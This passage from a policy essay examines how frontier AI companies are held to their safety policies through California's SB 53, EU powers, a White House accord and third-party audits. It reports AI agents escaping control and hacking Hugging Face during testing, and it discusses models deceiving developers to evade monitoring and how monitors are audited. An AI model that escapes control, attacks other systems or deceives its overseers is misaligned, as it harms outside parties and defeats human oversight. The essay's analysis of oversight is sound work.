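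The sample also depends on what evaluators were able to publish, so the 1,120 findings can't include any that a company vetoed or that disappeared when the company left an assessment. The sample will also miss some successes, because improvements that a company makes during a review, as Anthropic did during METR's 2025 review, are easy to overlook when counting responses to published findings.

Even so, the figure is a problem for outside evaluators, because the public can't distinguish a company that fixed a problem without saying so from one that did nothing. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes. Companies could voluntarily begin responding by publishing an answer to each serious finding. OpenAI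 did something close to this for gpt-oss when it said which of METR's recommendations it had adopted.

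## Laws that hold companies to their own policies

METR can criticise a company in public but can't fine it. California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, a 2025 law, if a large AI company fails to follow its own scaling policy, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework".

The law is narrower than its author, state senator Scott Wiener, first wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 was meant to put that advice into effect. A committee of the California Assembly described an early version as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Legislators then narrowed the bill further to satisfy opponents. According to a later Assembly analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.

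### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places its main duties on companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders often can't tell how much computing power went into a model, so they may not know whether the law covers it. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

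A company above both limits must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

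The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must describe how it "approaches" each one, but the legislature didn't specify where a threshold should lie or how well a safeguard should work. One topic is the use of third parties to assess risks, and a company could presumably write that it uses them when it sees fit. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness.

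| What the company provides | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | After a material change, within 30 days and with a justification | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
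| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office, in confidence |

The public therefore learns how a company says it manages the risks of internal use, but not what it found. The Office of Emergency Services will publish nothing about individual companies either. From 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the names removed and the figures combined.

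Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They also have to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was honest.

### What changes when a promise is enforceable

A company can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, doesn't report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty.

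These rules would simplify some of the earlier disputes. OpenAI took almost three months to publish its risk ratings for GPT-4o, but a company covered by the law must now publish summaries of its assessments by the day of release. Companies also take a greater risk if they revise a policy without announcing it. When xAI dropped its 50% limit on dishonest answers in June 2026, Zhu found no announcement of the change. If the limit was part of xAI's framework for complying with SB 53, and the change was material, xAI had 30 days to publish a justification.

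The law helps less when the wording of a rule is in dispute. Google and its critics disagreed about whether an update to Deep Think was a "material increase in performance". SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed that much.

SB 53 would still matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI said it had meant something narrower than it wrote. The law excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it has no such excuse for a company that breaks its own framework. OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that its reading was correct, whereas so far it has only had to disagree with its critics. Showing that it had sincerely intended that reading might not be enough.

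These laws don't make a bad policy better. Suppose SB 53 applies to Northfield, the imaginary company that runs a public biology exam and then blocks questions containing the names of listed pathogens. The attorney general can sue if Northfield skips the exam. But Northfield has complied with its framework once it runs the exam and blocks the names, even if a user gets help with a weapon by describing a pathogen instead of naming it. Under Northfield's other policy, which promises to release a model only if the danger is negligible, the attorney general would have to prove that the danger was more than negligible, mostly with evidence that Northfield holds. Northfield could also swap one policy for the other, as long as it published a reason within a month.

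The fines are small for companies of this size. The Midas Project noted in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and require the company to hand over documents, and a court might count several violations in one episode. But the penalty itself wouldn't much influence a company deciding whether to delay a major release for a month.

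### What employees can report

Many breaches leave no public trace, so the attorney general will probably need employees to report them. Nobody outside Anthropic noticed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, but the people running the tests presumably knew.

SB 53 forbids a company to punish certain employees for reporting that it has broken the law, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting it. Breaking the law now includes breaking the company's own framework. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report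 through it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. A software engineer who happened to discover a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

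The part of SB 53 that protects employees who report concerns doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they can report to. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. Even if that was the only reason, this part of the law probably wouldn't have protected him. To be protected, an employee has to take a concern to the authorities or to the right person inside the company, even though METR might understand it better.

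### Anthropic's two policies

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy.

The Midas Project objects that the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary one. It says Anthropic defined tiers of risk in the new framework but didn't tie any binding safeguards to them. The law therefore didn't bind Anthropic to the detailed promises in its voluntary policy, and the compliance framework left most decisions to the company. The Midas Project notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and warns that the rest of the industry will follow Anthropic's example.

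There are decent reasons to keep two documents. A voluntary policy can include ambitious goals that the company might miss, and the company can revise it as the science changes. If every sentence could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably cut the most ambitious goals, and outsiders would lose a useful account of the company's aims. Holden Karnofsky defended the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy on similar grounds. He argued that people write more honestly about risk when an unfavourable finding doesn't shut the company down.

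This argument justifies leaving uncertain goals out of the legal document, but it doesn't justify leaving out what Anthropic was already doing. The company had been running its ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, and with little extra effort it could have bound itself to keep them for any model that passed the weapons threshold. If the Midas Project's description is right, Anthropic chose not to, and outsiders can reasonably infer that it wanted the freedom to change its mind.

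SB 53 also covers some of what a company says about its voluntary policy, because it bans materially misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. Anthropic can break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching the framework that SB 53 requires, but if it then claimed to have kept the promise, the attorney general could plausibly sue over the claim.

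The separation between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal framework mattered less than one might expect when the company dropped its general commitment to pause in February. If the voluntary policy had been the legal framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish the new version with a justification, though not necessarily a good one. Anthropic published both anyway.

### Enforcement so far

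No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known, even after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Under the law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which in practice means dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. An AI system can therefore escape and attack another company without its developer having to tell the state.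 Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

OpenAI also wanted a stronger law by then, though it had opposed the original (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's November suit against OpenAI cites the older unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI publicly promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but failed to follow its internal policies. This kind of claim could cover more documents than SB 53 does, because a company's public assurances can mislead customers whether they appear in a legally required framework, a voluntary policy or a blog post.

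The complaint also suggests that a state can struggle to get evidence. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some of the rest, and a court hasn't yet decided. Still, if these allegations are true, METR had better access to OpenAI by invitation than the state had through its subpoenas.

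Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties. In November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, seeking a court order rather than fines. They too relied on the unfair-competition law, as the title of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates.

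### How the state could verify claims

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California chose to trust companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence could support better laws later.

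Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in the frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. The choice is difficult because more detail gives the state more to check but companies more ways to break the law, so they have a reason to keep each promise modest. On verification, Singer and colleagues call for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and for the government to get enough information about serious incidents. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step.

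SB 53 does more to support trust in companies' claims than to help outsiders verify them. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to demand the tests behind a company's summary, interview the staff who ran them or examine a model. One of the study's authors has since joined that office, so it should have someone who knows the problem well. The attorney general can investigate, but usually after something has gone wrong.

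California legislators are considering a stronger version of SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, AB 1, in the Assembly on 7 December 2026, with the attorney general as a co-sponsor. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that independent auditors would work inside the companies with the most advanced models. The bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treat AI systems that improve themselves as a catastrophic risk. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement", and strongly endorsed it on the expectation that legislators would fix its technical problems.

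A federal law could still override some or all of SB 53. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

### The European approach

European regulators have some powers that California's regulators lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*).

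These powers would have helped more with some of the disputes of early 2026 than with others. A regulator could have asked Google for the unpublished safety evaluations of Deep Think and probably learned fairly quickly whether they amounted to a full risk assessment. It could also have run its own autonomy tests on GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI had admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy, and the regulator would have had the same problem.

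Companies can comply with the European rules by signing a Code of Practice, and those that sign are presumed to have met their obligations. The Code lists the stages of a model's development at which a company must disclose information. Martino Lena complains that it largely lets the company decide what is relevant at each stage and how to describe it. Some sections require more, such as a justification of the level of risk the company accepts, but the company still decides how much justification is enough.

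The piece gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a much less capable model, and a reader comparing the two scores might not realise that the companies had scored refusals differently. An official with access to both companies' records could see the difference, but would need to know where in them to look.

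Martino Lena therefore wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where companies have to make such choices, and to require each company to state what it chose and why. Regulators could then compare companies and question the outliers without deciding in advance what the right answer was, which makes the proposal easier to adopt than a fixed safety standard. But a company could still make a reckless choice as long as it described the choice clearly. Hungary has proposed going further on access by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

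### Should the law say what a policy must contain?

Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie study and has since joined OpenAI, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe the content of companies' policies. Because the technology changes so quickly, he wants the people who build it to take the lead on standards.

Recent experience supports him on technical details. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests the company had used to argue that the risk was low. If California had written those tests into law in 2025, companies would have to keep running them long after the results stopped being informative. The main technical figure in SB 53 was the computing threshold, and AB 1 would cut it to a tenth only 14 months after the law passed. A company can correct a bad rule in its own policy within weeks, while a legislature may take years.

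One objection to these laws is that complying with a policy means little if the policy requires little. The Midas Project expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because in the group's view Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. Passing such an audit would not show whether the models were safe.

Ball's argument is much weaker against rules about how companies must write their policies. For example, a law could require a company to state before testing which results would mean that a model had crossed a threshold, but let the company choose the test. Legislators wouldn't need to understand the latest biology benchmark to write such a law. It would have helped with OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. Under such a law,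 a company could still set its thresholds too high, but outsiders would at least know what they were.

Setting a standard for companies is harder than holding them to their own policies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments define the outcomes they want and license private bodies to develop the technical methods. These bodies would compete for AI companies' business. The methods could then change quickly without being left to the AI companies, but the government would still have to define a measurable outcome. American nuclear regulators can set a numerical limit on the chance of core damage because engineers have accepted ways to estimate it. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, so a government that set such a limit for AI would have trouble telling which companies had met it.

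## Hired auditors and what an independent review would need

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). All six companies have scaling policies, but the other six companies that have them, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

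### The accord and its deadlines

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord, which calls for four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

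None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text leaves room for a later law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met on 15 October, adopted its charter and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

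The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
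| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, which is a little odd because the auditor will presumably check those standards. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor warns the company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standard will find it harder to criticise later.

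The board committees may also have no audit to discuss when they meet, because the companies have agreed when to hire an auditor but not when the auditor has to finish. They haven't said what the auditor will be able to see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The meeting isn't guaranteed either. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold it.

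### Six questions about a compliance review

GovAI, the research organisation where Williams and Freund assessed Anthropic's rewrite, has proposed a fairly modest audit. Its paper *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a review in which an independent outsider checks whether a company is following its own scaling policy but doesn't have to decide whether the policy is good.

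GovAI expects such reviews to make companies more likely to follow their policies, and to reassure both their own staff and outsiders. It also lists some drawbacks. A reviewer could leak secrets, the review costs money, and a bad result could damage the company's reputation. (The last of these is a drawback for the company, but it is also much of the reason a review might work.)

A company that wants a review has to decide who does it, what information the reviewers use, how they judge compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect the company's decisions, and when the review takes place. GovAI suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each of these six questions, so a company could start with a minimalist approach to one and a comprehensive approach to another.

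Another example from the imaginary company Northfield shows how much the answers matter. Suppose Northfield promises to run its 200-question biology exam every three months while it trains a model, and to pause training if the model gets more than 80% right. In September the software crashes after 150 questions. The model has 117 of those right, which is 78%, so the staff record a pass and continue training. If the model had got at least 44 of the missing 50 right, it would have been over the limit.

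Northfield could hire either of two reviewers:

| Question | A light review | A thorough review |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it? | An accounting firm | Accountants and AI evaluators together |
| What do they see? | Northfield's quarterly test reports | The reports, the original test logs and the staff who ran the tests |
| How do they judge compliance? | They check that a report exists for each quarter | They check that each test followed the policy |
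| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The scope, the findings and any breaches |
| What happens next? | Management considers the findings | Northfield repeats the test and the reviewer confirms the result |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Once a year, and also before a major release or after a serious incident |

The light review finds four reports and four passes, but the thorough one finds that Northfield never completed the September exam. After either review, Northfield could truthfully tell the public that an independent third party had reviewed its compliance.

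GovAI's question about how to judge compliance is harder to answer when the policy's wording is disputed. OpenAI and its critics read the same table differently when they argued about GPT-5.3-Codex, and a reviewer would have had to choose between the two readings. A sensible rule would be to hold the company to the ordinary meaning of the text unless it had published a different interpretation beforehand. Without that rule, the company could supply a convenient interpretation after the reviewer found a problem.

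Even a thorough compliance review would have passed Northfield's pathogen filter, which was easy to evade. Compliance reviews are still worth having because they can establish whether a company followed its own policy, which outsiders mostly can't do.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose much more ambitious audits. Auditors would verify companies' claims about safety and security, and judge the companies' practices against their own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and broader social harms such as addiction to AI.

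They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who tests one model thoroughly may miss a danger that comes from how staff use it, who can copy its weights, or how executives decide to release it. A model can also cause harm without being released, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how far they can be trusted. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and take less for granted at the higher ones.

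| Level | What the auditor needs | What a good result would tell an outsider | Could anyone do it in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period with a particular system, and information from the company | The system is as the company describes it, if the company's information is right | Yes, this was the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | The company's claims also hold up across its wider practices, though some trust is still necessary | Not yet, but it was a near-term goal |
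| AAL-3 | Broad access to systems and internal processes, with fewer assumptions | The claims hold up with much less trust in the company | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can withstand deception | The company isn't hiding anything that would materially change the result | No |

Anthropic's mistaken first answer to METR in 2025, about training pressure on its models' written reasoning, shows how the levels of auditing differ. An auditor at the lowest level might accept the answer and tell readers that the conclusion depended on it. With more access, an auditor could read the training records and interview the people who kept them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the records were complete and that nobody had trained the model on computers the company hadn't disclosed, and there is no practical way to do that yet.

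Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic since October 2026 is probably closer to AAL-2 than anything that existed when they wrote. An auditor at AAL-2 still has to trust the company about some things, so a favourable report can't prove that the company is honest.

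The levels are useful mainly because they would stop companies from using the word "audit" for every kind of review. If one company says it has passed an AAL-1 audit and another an AAL-2 audit, readers know the second result rests on more evidence. The accord has no such levels, so both companies could say they had met their commitment.

Audits also go out of date. A conclusion about a model may become misleading within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. They would occasionally review in depth the things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, add reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes quickly.

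Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, and could get more work and influence if companies adopted it, so some caution is warranted. But they also know what current reviews can't establish, and they say their own field's best work belongs on the bottom level.

### What the accord's auditors would check

Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). But the company decides what it intends. Northfield intended its filter to block a list of names, and the filter does, so an auditor could approve it without asking whether it makes anyone safer.

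This standard doesn't require the auditor to look at the scaling policy either. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system raises alarms correctly without checking whether the company tested its models on time or ignored a threshold. The companies could easily fix this by naming their scaling policies, and the frameworks they publish under California law, as statements of what they intend. The accord's audits would then include the compliance review that GovAI describes.

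They would still fall well short of what Brundage and colleagues want, because an auditor can't compare a company with best practice until someone has written it down. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, but the standards due in January are "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six auditors could all reach favourable conclusions while applying different tests.

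*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have a body of this kind, but the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules. Clayton used to run that commission, so he will know how much supervision matters to self-regulation.

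### Access and expertise

The accord doesn't specify what an auditor may see. Brundage and colleagues think access should be proportional to the audit's scope and assurance level, and could include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. For a narrow audit of whether monitoring works, an auditor might need only the monitoring logs, a list of the alarms that staff dismissed, and permission to stage some attacks.

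Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors primarily need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they can't get anything done. METR's experience mostly supports him, since it found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey by asking follow-up questions.

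Anthropic already gives METR this kind of access, and OpenAI has started a more limited pilot. The accord doesn't commit the other four companies to doing the same. An auditor at one of them could meet the accord's terms by reading a folder of documents the company put together.

In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance points out that the companies also haven't said who is qualified to audit them. She distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither kind of experience qualifies someone to assess everything.

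An accountant could have found Anthropic's late tests in 2024 by comparing dates, but would probably not have known that the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An AI researcher might have noticed that weakness immediately but not thought to check the dates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do. The accountants' professional body, the AICPA, has taken a small step in this direction with the AI Underwriting Company. They now offer a conventional review of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

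### Independence and payment

The accord requires an "independent" auditor but doesn't define independence. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships with a company before they start an audit, and to have someone else review the quality of their work. She also gives the clearest example of a conflict of interest: a firm that helps design a company's controls and then reports favourably on them.

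The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes several of the signatories, describes three ways companies use outside assessors: to confirm the company's own results, to test the model with different methods, or to supply expertise and staff the company lacks. All three can make a model safer, but an assessor who supplies expertise is partly doing the company's own work. If Northfield hires three biologists to write its exam, it shouldn't also hire them to evaluate the exam.

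Payment is a more general problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one, which will probably also be cheaper. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. They also call for an urgent search for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign each company an auditor paid from that fund.

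The government could also assess the companies itself. In a June 2026 commentary on one AI developer's proposals for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that a market of private assessors would have to start from scratch. It thought that, with only about five leading AI companies to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent. Such a system would be independent of the companies, but an administration that has told them to police themselves might not be a demanding assessor, and a hostile one could use its access to punish a company it disliked.

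Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how hard the funding question is. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic admits in the announcement that no settled system exists for funding such work, and that there is no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one AI company for its survival, which is an advantage over a small nonprofit. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a broader interest in AI's good reputation.

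METR takes no money from AI companies but still depends on them for access, so an auditor's contract should also require the company to announce publicly if it ends the work early.

Auditors who work inside a company may also come to like the people there. Chiodo worries about the effect of giving them a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." The worry is fair, though employee-like access didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in November about the early warning threshold. Companies and auditors could reduce the risk by rotating the team's members and having colleagues who have never worked inside the company review the conclusions.

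### Publication and consequences

The accord's reports go to a committee of the company's board. This is useful because directors can overrule executives, but it doesn't help anyone outside the company. OpenAI promised audits in 2023 and Anthropic has promised yearly compliance reviews, but the public can't tell whether any took place. All six signatories could have excellent audits in 2027 without outsiders being able to tell.

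Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, the executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. Every report would follow a standard structure covering scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. I think a company should at least publish the auditor's name, what the auditor examined, what the company refused to let them examine, and whether any serious problem remains. A company could do all of this without revealing how its models work.

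Someone also has to decide what the company may redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that the company keep the right to redact material that was sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thought that reserving any such right in a first proposal meant "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, since some details would help attackers. The rule against redacting unfavourable findings is a good one, but a finding can be both unfavourable and proprietary. In that case, the auditor needs to be free to say that something important is missing.

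The accord is clearer about consequences inside the company. An internal team and the board committee must both make sure the company fixes any problems. But the accord doesn't specify a deadline, who confirms that the fix works, or whether a release has to wait. Casper and colleagues found no documented response from companies to 86% of serious published findings, so a promise to fix "issues" gives little assurance unless the auditor later checks that the company has fixed them.

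Suppose an auditor finds that a signatory's monitoring system misses half of the attacks on it. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, which asks the staff to fix it. The staff say the repair will take two months, and the company releases a new model in the meantime. The company has arguably kept every commitment, because it has hired the auditor, received the report and begun the repair. If the accord had required the company to delay its next release over a serious unresolved finding, or the auditor to publish the finding after 30 days, the company would have had a stronger reason to hurry.

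The task force has told the companies that it will not tolerate "inadequate corrective action", but it has not announced a penalty. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that making companies liable for severe harm would give their other obligations consequences, as long as following the rules didn't automatically protect them from lawsuits. An audit could then be used in court as evidence of what a company knew and when.

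### The comparison with financial auditing

People who propose AI audits often point to accounting. Investors can't inspect a company's books, so an independent firm does it for them and publishes an opinion. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. An AI company can presumably let auditors see its test results in the same way.

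The history of accounting also shows why independence needs rules. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

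The accord also has a committee of independent directors, but it may not meet until a month after the company has hired an auditor. If executives choose the auditor before the committee meets, they will have picked the reviewer of their own work. The companies could avoid this at no cost by having the committee approve the choice.

Financial auditors also have an agreed set of rules. They judge whether a company's accounts fairly present its position under accounting standards, and two competent auditors would usually agree. AI auditing has no comparable rules for how to show that a model can't help someone make a weapon.

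Financial auditors' other advantage is that they can get evidence from outside the company. They can ask a bank to confirm that a company has $50 million in its account, but there may be nobody outside an AI company who can confirm that it has trained no more powerful model than the one it has shown the auditor. METR, for example, couldn't directly verify how much extra computing power had gone into Anthropic's newer models. Cloud providers could sometimes confirm how much computing power a company had used, but not what it had used it for.

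So the comparison with financial auditing works better for compliance than for adequacy. Auditors have checked things like whether a company ran a test on the promised day for a century, but their methods don't help much with the scientific question of whether the test would reveal a dangerous model.

A financial audit doesn't show that a company is a good investment either. Most investors understand this from long experience, but the public has had no such experience with AI audits.

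### Objections to hiring auditors

Companies worry most about their secrets. An auditor with access to model weights or training methods could leak them or be hacked. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also analyse some records and give the auditors only the results, though they would then have to trust the system. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't remove the conflict over what to publish, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

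Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or about 1% of the roughly $20 billion a year it was reportedly earning in the spring. Cost would be a serious problem for a small developer, and Desai, whose firm would benefit from more audits, accepts that requirements should match the risk. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a company's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and that assessors more often repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is a reasonable way to save money as long as the assessor chooses which tests to repeat.

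The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, because nobody could audit the work of a role missing from the audit team. Almost no one could carry out a complete audit under that requirement.

But a useful audit needs far fewer people. METR has six staff working inside Anthropic, and teams of that size for all six signatories would take 36 people. Surely that many people have the right skills, but it is hard to find ones who don't already work for an AI company, hold its shares or hope to join it. The companies have also promised to hire auditors within four weeks, which leaves little time to look. A compliance review would be easier to staff than a full audit, which is one reason to start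 there.

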